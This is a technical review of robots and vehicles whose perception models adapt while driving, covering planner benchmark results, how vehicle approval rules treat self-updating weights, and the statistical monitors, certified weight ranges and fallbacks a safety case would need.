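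The table gives results from tests in which other road users replay their recorded movements. Progress is relative to the human driver, and the drift column shows nuPlan scores under the strongest slow disturbance.

| Planner | Method | nuPlan score | New-city score | New-city progress | New-city drives without an at-fault collision | nuPlan score with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.2 | 89.3% | 70.5 |
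| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36.2 | 86.0% | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 89.0% | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 48.7 | 78.9% | 52.9 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 89.3% | 87.1 |

CaRL had by far the best score in the new cities, but it caused collisions just as often as the rule-based planner. Its lead came mostly from progress, because the other planners tended to wait too long or stop altogether. Of the three imitation planners tested, only Diffusion Planner was clearly more prone to dangerous failures, although Canevaro and colleagues describe imitation planners in general that way. All five planners caused a collision in more than 10% of drives, which would be unacceptable on a road.

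The scores also depend on how the simulator moves other cars. When those cars react to the planner, PLUTO's score in the new cities rises from 36.7 to 63.0, much closer to CaRL's 70.3. Canevaro and colleagues also relaxed several scoring limits for the new cities, for example by accepting a time to collision of 0.5 seconds instead of 1, because the human drivers would otherwise have scored only about 65. With the original limits, the planners' scores would probably have dropped even further.

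CaRL learned by trial and error, so it trained on the consequences of its own mistakes, much as RMA's adaptation module did. But its training also rewarded progress, safety and comfort, which the benchmark measures. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these advantages. *DriveZero* (2026) transfers this kind of learning to a camera model by training it on paths driven by a reinforcement-learning planner. The camera model has a frozen image network with small trainable additions. Comparing it with the same model trained on human paths would help isolate the benefit.

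For the drift test, Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the car's acceleration and steering in two ways. One adds independent random errors at every step. The other produces errors that persist for about half a second, like a gust of wind:

next error = error − 2 × error × Δt + σ × √Δt × random number

Here Δt is the length of a step in seconds and σ sets the strength. At the same σ, the slow errors are typically about half as large as the independent ones, but they harmed driving more. At the highest strength, PlanTF's nuPlan score fell from 84.3 to 52.0 with independent errors and to 42.7 with slow ones. Slow errors push the car the same way for several steps, whereas independent errors partly cancel. In one example, a car driven by Diffusion Planner drifted into oncoming traffic over several seconds.

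In the new cities, the same slow errors lowered PlanTF's score by only 10.9 points, compared with 41.6 on nuPlan. Its score there was already low, and bad steering does little further harm when the car hardly moves, so the smaller drop doesn't mean PlanTF handled the errors better.

With fixed weights, CaRL's score on nuPlan fell by less than 7 points under drift. The benchmark doesn't include a controller like Neural-Fly's, which estimates a slow disturbance and cancels it, though that would be a natural comparison.

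### What a fair comparison would hold equal

To test whether adaptation helps a car in a new city, engineers could train one network and run it in three forms: frozen, with a hidden state that tracks conditions, and with weights that update during the drive. Any difference in performance would then come from the form of adaptation, provided the engineers also controlled the following factors.

All three forms need the same pretrained features and the same training drives, none of them through the test streets. Otherwise, a transformer with DINO could beat a liquid network with a small convolutional front end simply because of DINO. The test should also include a frozen model with broader training. For example, *CityGen* (2026) compares models trained only in Singapore with one trained in both Singapore and Boston, which it treats as an approximate upper limit for Boston.

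Sevinc, Wu and Cruz (2025), in *Towards Closing the Domain Gap with Event Cameras*, trained the same convolutional network on mostly daytime images from either a greyscale camera or an event camera, which records changes in brightness. On recorded night drives, the steering error was 18.1 degrees with the greyscale camera and 11.8 with the event camera. After training on daytime images alone, the errors were 21.4 and 20.8 degrees, so the event camera had a clear advantage only when the training data included some night driving. The small line-following car that changed its weights while driving also used an event camera, which may explain some of its robustness.

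The models should also receive the same information about the car. P²-TTA learns from the car's observed motion, so a fixed-weight model compared with it should get that motion as an input.

In the Tempora tests, Tent took about 2.5 times as long as prediction alone. At that rate, the plain transformer in VISTA would take about 42 ms per image with Tent. Using frozen DINO features instead would take about 40 ms, and they raised its success from 57% to 84%. These timings come from different hardware and networks, but they show why an adaptive model has to beat a larger frozen model as well as its own frozen copy.

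In closed-loop tests, every model should drive the same long routes with the same disturbances and traffic. If the true success rates are 85% and 90%, a test needs roughly 700 drives per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if it compares the models route by route. The models should also avoid batch normalisation, because it can make weight adaptation fail on consecutive video frames for reasons unrelated to the new city.

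No published study appears to meet all of these conditions. Fang and colleagues ran the same driving models with and without adaptation, but tested the change of city only on recorded drives. Quach and colleagues gave their liquid network and LSTM the same type of convolutional front end, but neither they nor Clement and colleagues included a transformer on frozen features. The closest match is the comparison in walking robots between RMA and the robust policy, which were trained on the same range of simulated conditions.

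Indirect comparisons can show the rough size of each effect. In VISTA, the plain transformer lost 42.8 points in unfamiliar conditions, but only 11.5 with BLIP-2 features, a 73% smaller loss. In a different simulator, with image noise instead of new surroundings, P²-TTA recovered between 11% and 40% of the lost driving score for the four models that had lost a substantial amount. The tests differ too much to show that frozen features work better than adaptation, but the gain from those features is large enough that any comparison should include them.

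Engineers can combine pretrained features with adaptation. MAGIC-VFM adjusts four coefficients on top of frozen visual features, and the drone policy in *GRaD-Nav++* (2025) combines pretrained CLIP features with a small network that estimates current conditions. Researchers would need to test such a system with each part switched off in turn to find out whether adaptation adds to the benefit of pretrained features.

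## Rules for vehicles and robots whose models change after approval

Rules for road vehicles are written on the assumption that engineers test each new version of a model before any car uses it. They provide no clear way to approve a model that changes on the road, such as a robotaxi's camera model that adjusts its own normalisation layers in thick fog. EU machinery law does provide a way to approve robots whose models change during use, through an outside assessment. A fixed-weight model that only updates its hidden state in the fog is legally much simpler, because the approved software stays the same.

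### A UN regulation that is not yet in force

On 24 June 2026, governments at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that sets technical rules for vehicles, voted to adopt the first global rules on self-driving cars (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The version that leads to vehicle approvals, Regulation No. 185, must still pass a six-month objection period, which began on 30 July when the United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will enter into force in late January 2027.

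*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, gives the number of parties as 62, so 13 would have to object to block the regulation. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. Once the regulation is in force, a car approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China backed the same technical rules under a separate agreement, which does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals.

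Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises documents from the UN talks. It does not apply to driver assistance. If the fog model were part of an assistance system, it would come under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the World Forum. The driver would then remain responsible.

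According to a meeting report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the new rules rely less on strict pass-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), which summarises the version for the separate agreement, lists simulation, track tests and real roads as sources of evidence. Passing a standard fog test would therefore not be enough for a robotaxi maker, which would have to show that the car stays safe as the fog model's weights change. No authority has yet decided such a case under Regulation 185.

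Approval authorities may have little to guide them at first. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), governments may adopt the official guidance in March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect. Authorities also lack a frame of reference for auditing how makers develop AI, according to UNECE's *AI*, a proposal for a new expert group. The UN working group on automated driving has left the question of updates and their thresholds to future work.

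### Whether a weight change is a software update

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires vehicle makers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the maker must check whether it affects any function that an authority has approved and, if so, contact that authority.

This works well if the company collects images from foggy drives, retrains the model at its offices and sends the new version to every car. The company can test that version, and the authority can approve it if necessary.

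It is much less clear how the regulation applies to a model that updates itself. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, which would include a network's weights. But it defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and a gradient step computed inside the car is hardly a package. There are two ways to read this:

- Each step creates a new version, which the maker has to assess before use. At 30 steps a second, that would be 108,000 versions an hour, so the rule would in effect forbid the method.
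- The steps are part of the approved design and need no further approval. The original approval would then have to cover every set of weights that the car could reach.

The maker's duty to keep a register of approved software versions favours the stricter reading. The register must include data, such as checksums, that show whether the software in a car is approved. After the first gradient step in the fog, the weights would no longer match their checksum.

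Experts in the UN talks have also leaned towards the stricter reading. In a 2022 meeting recorded in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' representative agreed that a new version of approved AI software needs approval before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union said that such software would also have to be frozen and tested first. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn incrementally in the field, and engineers must validate and assess a retrained version before they release it under Regulation 156.

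The World Forum's own guidance is slightly looser. Under UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), AI updates must not "significantly modify certified functions" without renewed certification. A manufacturer could argue that a small correction for fog is not significant. Changing only a few weights would not prove this, because much of the model's behaviour depends on its normalisation layers. The document is not law, and its drafters replaced the word "resolution" in its title with "guidance document" because the text was not mature enough.

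A model that adapts only through its hidden state keeps the weights that the authority approved, so the approval covers how it responds to fog, even if no one tested it in fog. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues argue in the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024) that it makes earlier validation obsolete. They are discussing fine-tuning before release, but their argument applies at least as strongly to a car that fine-tunes itself.

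UNECE's *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* (2026) would add the rules on software identification to regulations on braking, steering and several other functions. The proposal was still under review in September 2026.

### EU approval and the parking garage

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out how authorities approve the driving system of a fully automated vehicle. Since 2022, makers have been able to sell up to 1,500 such vehicles of each type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since 24 March 2026, prepares to lift that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

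The parking rules show how a self-updating model could leave its approved limits without anyone installing new software. The maker must specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. In tests, the authority places an object of that size in the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop. Suppose the maker specifies a child 90 centimetres tall, but the model adapts to mist on an open parking deck and begins to miss children shorter than 110 centimetres. The car would no longer meet its specification, even though it passed every test before sale.

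The same rules require a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system may drive. A manufacturer that wanted to use adaptation to let the system drive in thicker fog would have to assess that change beforehand. The requirement does not mention a model whose abilities drift while the permitted conditions stay the same.

More general EU law on vehicle approval requires manufacturers to report changes to the details recorded in an approval. The authority then decides whether to amend the approval or require a new one. A retrained model for the whole fleet fits this procedure, but updates in the fog would fit only if the approval already described the learning method and its limits.

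### How far the AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has little direct effect on robotaxis because it leaves vehicles and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, and most of its duties for high-risk AI do not apply to them. However, the Commission must take the Act's main safety requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. Future rules for cars could therefore include some version of the Act's provisions on systems that keep learning after deployment.

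Two of those provisions are relevant. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A camera model that adapts by training on its own predictions has this kind of feedback loop.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, provided that the first assessment covered them. This is the closest that EU law comes to approving a model's future changes along with the model. The exemption would suit a car that switches between two tested sets of weights, one for clear weather and one for fog. A model that adapts freely is harder to exempt, because the provider must determine in advance how both the system and its performance will change. The provider can limit how far each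 weight may move, but it is much harder to determine how every model within those limits will perform.

### The United States and China

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the fog model would not need federal approval before sale. If it proved dangerous, the maker would have to recall the cars. Self-certification makes it easier to introduce an adapting model, but regulators might not assess it until after a crash. In January, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft global rules, partly to help it decide on future domestic action.

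China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. When a car that needs no human backup cannot continue, the standard requires it to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is, and switch on its hazard lights. Stopping is the main alternative to adapting the model in fog, and engineers can test it before release. However, a car that stops in its lane in fog may be hit from behind.

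### Robots and aircraft

EU law explicitly covers robot safety functions that change through learning. The 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, calls this "self-evolving behaviour". If a machine-learning system with such behaviour performs a safety function, the manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body rather than declare on its own that the system meets the rules.

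The regulation also requires the maker to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and to consider there how it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. The machine may not change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.

Whether the maker needs an independent assessment therefore depends on which part of the robot adapts. Wild Visual Navigation updates the scores that estimate which ground a walking robot can cross. If a separate system with fixed weights stops the robot before it hits someone, these scores may affect only the route, and the assessment would probably not apply to them. If the same scores determine when the robot has to stop for a person, they perform a safety function and the maker needs the assessment.

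Robots on public streets fit the vehicle rules less well. UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) concludes that delivery robots and urban shuttles may need a vehicle category of their own.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a more restrictive approach. Its March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train before approval and then freeze, but not models that learn in operation. An aircraft maker therefore could not use it to support a camera model that updates itself while flying through clouds. It is less clear how the guidance applies to a controller like Neural-Fly, which keeps its network frozen but changes 12 coefficients under a fixed law. Engineers have long treated such changes as part of a control system, although the X-15 shows that they can still be unsafe.

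### What the voluntary standards ask

Companies can also follow published safety standards. These are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a company can use them to show an authority or a court that it worked carefully.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera can't see through fog. It calls for makers to monitor for hazardous conditions after release and to reassess the system when they find new ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles and includes monitoring and reassessment during use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case that the maker keeps up to date as the product and its surroundings change.

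All three suit a company that learns of a problem on the road, develops a fix and releases it. If the model changes itself before anyone looks at the data, a reassessment comes too late for that drive. In a 2024 survey, Ullrich and colleagues found that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in covering a system's whole life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800, published shortly afterwards, fills part of that gap.

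Practitioners are asking for similar controls. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises an industry panel that considered control over retraining as important as a model's measured performance. The panel also noted that regulators and buyers increasingly ask how companies control updates and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### One model for the fleet or one for each car

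Robotaxi companies have good reasons to prefer updates that reach every car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, recalled all 672 of its driverless vehicles in 2024 after one hit a utility pole. It updated the software and map data for the whole fleet, so one car's mistake led to a correction in all of them. Waymo has also described using its cars as mobile weather stations that measure fog and rain as they drive. The company can use these measurements to decide where cars should operate, without letting each car retrain itself.

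The strongest reason for a uniform fleet is that it produces more evidence about each model. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 50,000 kilometres a year. If they all run the same model, the company gains 50 million kilometres of experience with it each year. If every car adapts separately, each model gains at most 50,000 kilometres, and its weights keep changing during that time. A fault that causes one crash every 5 million kilometres would cause about ten crashes a year in the uniform fleet, and engineers could trace them to one version. In the adapting fleet, the same ten crashes might come from ten different models.

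Investigators would also need to know which weights a car was using when it crashed. A car could record these if its adaptation method changes only a small share of them. P²-TTA, for example, changes 30,208 parameters in UniAD. At 2 bytes each, one copy of them takes about 60 kilobytes, and an hour of updates at 30 a second takes about 6.5 gigabytes. A car could store all of that or keep only the last few minutes. For a method that changes every weight, the record would be thousands of times larger.

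But cars that all run the same model also share its faults. An update that causes errors in a certain kind of fog will cause them at the same time in every car driving through such fog. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Cars that adapt separately would be less likely to fail identically, though they could still go wrong in the same way if they start from the same model and use the same update rule.

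The main argument for adaptation is speed. A company may need weeks to collect images, retrain a model, test it and obtain approval, while fog may clear within hours. Ullrich and colleagues write that when a model's assumptions no longer hold, engineers can either narrow the conditions in which it operates or change the method so that it works in the new ones. A robotaxi company can narrow the conditions by keeping its cars at the depot in fog, but this does not help a car that is already on a motorway when the fog forms.

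Car companies can learn from many cars without giving each its own model. Li and colleagues suggest federated learning for factories with strict privacy rules. Each site trains on its own data, and a central system combines the resulting weights. Car companies could do the same and test the combined model before releasing it. If cars collected data in fog, the update would help them the next time they met fog, but it would arrive too late to help while they were collecting the data.

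The Netherlands has proposed a different compromise in the UN talks. Authorities would examine the management system a company uses to develop and change its AI, so that not every model update would need a new approval. This could speed up releases to a fleet. It might also cover a car that updates itself within seconds, depending on how much testing the approved process had to include.

Fog is a weak example for advocates of adaptation, because every carmaker knows about it and can train for it. The strongest case for adaptation is a condition that nobody foresaw. But a carmaker cannot test its update method on such a condition before approval, so the authority would have to trust the method where there is least evidence that it works.

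## What a safety case for an adapting model would have to show

Test results are evidence about the version of a model that engineers tested. If a model changes its own weights in use, its maker has to show that the update process and every set of weights it could produce are safe. Researchers have developed methods that could help show this, but have tested most of them separately, and more often on photographs or forecasts than on robots.

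### Three hundred million miles for one version

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a failure to show that failures are rare:

miles = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Here C is the required confidence and F is the failure rate per mile. By this formula, showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 death per 100 million miles, slightly under the 1.09 recorded on American roads in 2013, would take about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

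The calculation assumes that the software stays the same throughout. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. If the company updates its hundred cars weekly, the fleet drives about 420,000 miles on each version. A week without a death shows only that the death rate is below roughly 700 per 100 million miles. A car that updates its weights 30 times a second drives 37 centimetres on each version at the same speed.

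Another engineer replied in the same thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation is still useful as a best case. If a company has too few miles to support its claim even assuming nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

Old evidence can keep some of its value after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor could be 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised this to 89.9%. In this example, 1,000 old scenarios could replace only about 120 new ones.

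That example is easier because the new conditions can be assumed to be no worse than the old ones, which isn't a safe assumption for a robot that moves from summer into snow. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also kept the car's software fixed and left updates to future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies similar reasoning to new software versions, but the assessor still needs a justified belief about how the new version compares with the old one. With unsupervised adaptation, it is difficult to justify believing that the adapted model is no worse than before, because many methods performed worse than the unadapted network in long tests.

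Engineers can avoid part of the problem by testing the starting weights and the update rule together. If every robot starts each trip with the same weights and follows the same rule, all the trips test one process, even though the weights diverge along the way, so the company can pool the miles. But the pooled result averages over the weather on those trips, so it gives little information about the first trip in freezing rain. The company also has to restart the mile count whenever it changes the update rule.

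### Five claims for a delivery robot

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in traditional engineering the case largely stabilises once engineers have validated the system, and remains stable until the next design change. An adapting model may change again within a second.

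Suppose a delivery robot travels along pavements at up to 1.5 metres a second. Its camera network marks pavement, road and people, and adapts the scales and biases of its normalisation layers when snow covers the ground. A laser scanner and a brake with fixed software can stop the robot. The maker wants to show that the robot keeps off the road and stops for people as reliably in snow as on clear pavement. It could support this with five claims:

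1. Adaptation keeps the weights within a range that engineers have checked.
2. The robot detects conditions that the evidence does not cover.
3. The robot detects updates that make the network worse.
4. A tested fallback can bring the robot to a safe stop.
5. The robot records its updates so that it can reverse them.

### A range of weights that engineers can check

The simplest range is a short list of weight sets. Engineers could prepare and test one set each for dry ground, rain, slush and packed snow, and let the robot switch among them. The robot could not then adjust to any other conditions.

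*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) certifies a continuous range instead. The method searches for a lower and upper limit for each weight, such that the network meets a chosen standard with any combination of weights inside the limits. If an update moves a weight outside its limits, the system sets it to the nearest allowed value. The guarantee holds whatever images caused the update, even if someone tampered with them. P²-TTA's limit is weaker because it restricts how fast a driving model's weights move but not how far.

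To check a range of weights, the method calculates the lowest and highest number each part of the network could produce. If the input is 2 and the weight can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the output lies between 1.8 and 2.2. After another weight with the same limits, it lies between 1.62 and 2.42. The intervals widen with each layer, and in a large network they are much wider than the range of outputs the network can actually produce. In a deep network, the method may therefore certify only tiny changes to the early layers, leaving them almost frozen.

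The evidence comes from a sample of labelled images, so the certificate needs a margin for chance:

required accuracy on the sample = guaranteed accuracy + √[ln(1/β) / 2N]

N is the number of images and β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 images and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy therefore requires a calculated worst-case accuracy of at least 93.9% on the sample.

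The most likely gap is that the sample covers the wrong conditions. If it contains only clear pavement, the certificate proves that adapting to snow won't ruin the network's performance on clear pavement. That is useful once the snow melts, but it doesn't establish how well the network performs in snow. Labelled snow images would fix this, but engineers who have them could also use them for training before release. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, small photographs and text, and with the photographs they changed only the network's last layer after the first task. A robot that adapts normalisation layers throughout its network would be a much harder case.

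### Detecting conditions outside the evidence

An OOD detector typically scores how unfamiliar each image is and warns when the score passes a threshold. The score might measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes conditions outside the operational design domain from conditions inside it that the model has not learned. If the maker approves the delivery robot for light snow but trains it on very few snowy images, light snow is permitted but unfamiliar. A thermometer and a weather forecast can help keep the robot within its permitted conditions, but they can't detect gaps in what the network has learned.

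Even a good detector produces many false warnings when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose one catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that 1% of images are unfamiliar. In 10,000 images, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also flags 495 familiar ones, so 84% of its warnings are false. Waiting for several warnings in a row helps less than one might expect, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and tend to cause the same error.

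Real detectors can do worse than this. The entropy signal in Centaur, for example, missed more than a third of the driving plans that scored zero.

Some shift detectors have a guaranteed limit on false warnings. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes one that rarely issues a warning if the new data are exchangeable with the training data, meaning that their order carries no information. A similar limit on missed shifts would require knowing what the new conditions look like. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) notes that some methods detect only one type of shift.

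The maker could measure both error rates by testing the detector on conditions withheld during development, such as hail, road salt and glare from ice. The miss rate would still be unknown for conditions nobody thought to include.

Adaptation can also disable the detector. If the detector uses features from the adapting network, an update that brings the features of snow closer to those of clear pavement will lower snow's unfamiliarity score. Taking the features from a frozen copy of the network is safer.

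### Watching for harmful updates without labels

Nobody corrects the delivery robot's mistakes as it drives, so a monitor has to infer them from something it can measure. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use a method called testing by betting. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the assumption that the network's entropy has the same distribution as in familiar conditions. For each image, it calculates u, the share of familiar images that had lower entropy. Its wealth then changes as follows:

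new wealth = old wealth × [1 + ε × (u − 0.5)]

The system has to choose the bet ε before it processes the image. If nothing has changed, u averages 0.5, and no betting strategy gains money on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the robot drives, so the monitor can raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. With ε = 1, an image with u = 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and nine such images in a row trigger the alarm.

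A change in entropy need not be harmful, since snow could make the network less certain but no less accurate. Missing new mistakes would be worse than raising a false alarm. This could happen because Bar and colleagues adapt their network by pushing its entropy back towards the familiar distribution, so the network could make new mistakes without triggering the alarm.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, test for harm more directly. Their monitor raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the adapting network's average error has risen above its original error by more than a set tolerance. An earlier method, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), needs the true error on each new example. Schirmer and colleagues use the network's uncertainty instead. For a simple error rate, their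 bound amounts to:

error rate now ≥ share of images now flagged as uncertain − share originally flagged but correct

Suppose the network gets 6% of 1,000 labelled images of clear pavement wrong. The monitor flags 100 of these images, including 60 that the network got right, so it falsely flags 6% of all images. In snow, the monitor flags 30% of images. If the false-flag rate has not risen, the network now gets at least 30 − 6 = 24% of images wrong. With a tolerance of 5 points above the original error rate, the limit is about 11%, so the monitor raises an alarm once it has enough images to rule out chance.

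The bound holds only if flagged correct answers don't increase by much more than unflagged mistakes do. Schirmer and colleagues found that this assumption held in nearly all their tests of adapting networks, but checking it requires labels from the new conditions, so the delivery robot's maker would need labelled drives in snow.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones, which is a bigger problem for safety. If the network starts to label snow-covered road as pavement with high confidence, the monitor may flag only 8% of images. The lower bound on the error rate is then 2%, which is true but useless if half the answers are wrong. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay before an alarm may be too long where late detection has serious consequences.

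The monitor also relies on the average error since the start of the test, so it can be slow to detect a sudden rise. Suppose the robot has processed 10,000 batches at an error rate of 6%, and a bad update raises the rate to 50%. Even with perfect labels, the average would take nearly 1,300 more batches to pass 11%. Restarting the average on every trip would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

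In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps when heavy noise damaged the photographs, and raised none on undamaged ones. It also detected a network that had collapsed into assigning every image to one class. But uncertainty was a poor signal for methods that adapt only the last layer, and the monitor missed severe shifts until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different measure.

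### When the data overlap

The statistical guarantees above require independent or at least exchangeable data, and consecutive camera frames are neither. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of overlapping data on a betting-based monitor for time-series forecasts. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values.

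In simulations where nothing harmful happened, the monitor raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had its own answers, and in 58 or 59 when the answers overlapped. The model was not adapting, so the overlap alone broke the guarantee.

Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee in that simulation. On real data, it reduced the share of runs with an alarm from about two thirds to about 4%. The delivery robot could likewise use one image every ten seconds instead of ten images a second. Collecting nine suspicious images would then take 90 seconds, during which the robot could travel 135 metres.

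Han and colleagues also found that adaptation can hide a lasting change. Their adapting model adjusted to the change within 96 steps, after which its errors gave little sign of it, while a frozen copy's errors stayed high. A robot should therefore monitor both copies. The protective responses also need testing, because some that Han and colleagues tried acted too often on clean data or failed when bad data kept arriving. Their tests used forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and traffic, whose true values eventually become known, so the results suggest a risk for camera networks but don't measure how those networks behave.

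### Trying an update on a second copy

The robot could also test an update before using it. A second copy of the network, with the candidate weights, would process the same images as the copy that is driving, but would not steer. Gao and colleagues treat validation, release and activation as separate steps, so a robot can hold approved weights without using them.

Without labels, the maker cannot tell which copy is right when they disagree. The laser scanner can settle some cases, because when it detects something at leg height, the maker can check whether the candidate network also marked an obstacle. Even if the candidate recognises all of the first 60 pedestrians, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 5%. At one pedestrian a minute, that trial takes an hour, and the snow may have turned to slush by then.

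This trial is also open-loop, so an update that makes the robot drive worse could still pass it, as one would have passed a test of path error in *ContinualDrive*.

### A fallback that works on ice

In the Simplex design, a monitor watches the learned controller and switches to a much simpler, verified controller when it detects danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes this design among its proposals for robots and vehicles that rely on large pretrained models. The design suits adapting models because engineers don't have to prove that the large network is safe, provided that the simple controller can always take over in time.

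*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller with similar modes for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down if radiation passes one threshold, and halts and waits for retrieval if radiation passes a second. In both modes, it ignores its operator's commands, which prevents an unsafe override. This controller is simple enough for software to check every sequence of events that its mathematical model allows. The delivery robot could use the same modes, with alarms from its monitors in place of radiation readings.

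Such a proof is only as good as its assumptions about the world. The distance a robot needs to brake is

distance = speed² / (2 × friction × 9.81)

On dry pavement (friction coefficient 0.6), a delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second can stop in 19 centimetres. On ice (0.1), it needs 115 centimetres. If engineers verified the brake only on dry ground, with a half-metre safety zone, the robot could slide into a pedestrian on ice even if the fallback software worked as designed. The evidence therefore has to include braking tests on ice, with worn tyres and with snow falling in front of the scanner.

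Halting is also dangerous in the middle of a road crossing. To reach the far side, the robot has to detect where the pavement begins, using the network that may have just failed. This hidden dependence is probably the most likely gap in the fallback claim. The robot could retrace its path from a record of its wheel movements, but that record becomes inaccurate when the wheels slip on snow.

### Retesting the safeguards with the network

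Each safeguard works with a particular version of the network, so updating the network can make a safeguard fail even if the safeguard's code hasn't changed.

The monitor's threshold is one example. Tent makes a network more confident over time, so a threshold that once separated good predictions from bad ones may later flag almost nothing. Schirmer and colleagues found a fixed threshold insufficient, so they choose a new one for each adapted network by running that network on the same 1,000 labelled images. At 20 milliseconds an image, this would take the delivery robot 20 seconds per update. The new threshold corrects for a general rise in confidence, but not for a rise that affects only snowy images, because the labelled images show familiar conditions.

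A safety filter checks each command and changes any that look unsafe. Suppose the delivery robot's filter limits the robot's speed whenever the camera network marks a person within three metres. If an update makes the network miss small children, the filter will let the robot pass them at full speed. A filter that used the laser scanner instead would not have this fault, though it might slow the robot for every bin and lamp post.

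The fallback can fail because the robot begins to behave differently. Before adapting, the network might find so little passable ground in snow that the robot moves at 1 metre a second and can stop on ice in 51 centimetres. After a successful update, the robot might move at 1.5 metres a second and need more than twice that distance to stop, so the old braking tests would no longer apply.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers version the specifications that connect components and revise them along with the model, its data and its permitted conditions. This is practical for new releases but not for updates the robot makes while operating. For those updates, the maker has to test the safeguards across the whole permitted range of weights or make them independent of the adapting network.

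### A record that makes updates reversible

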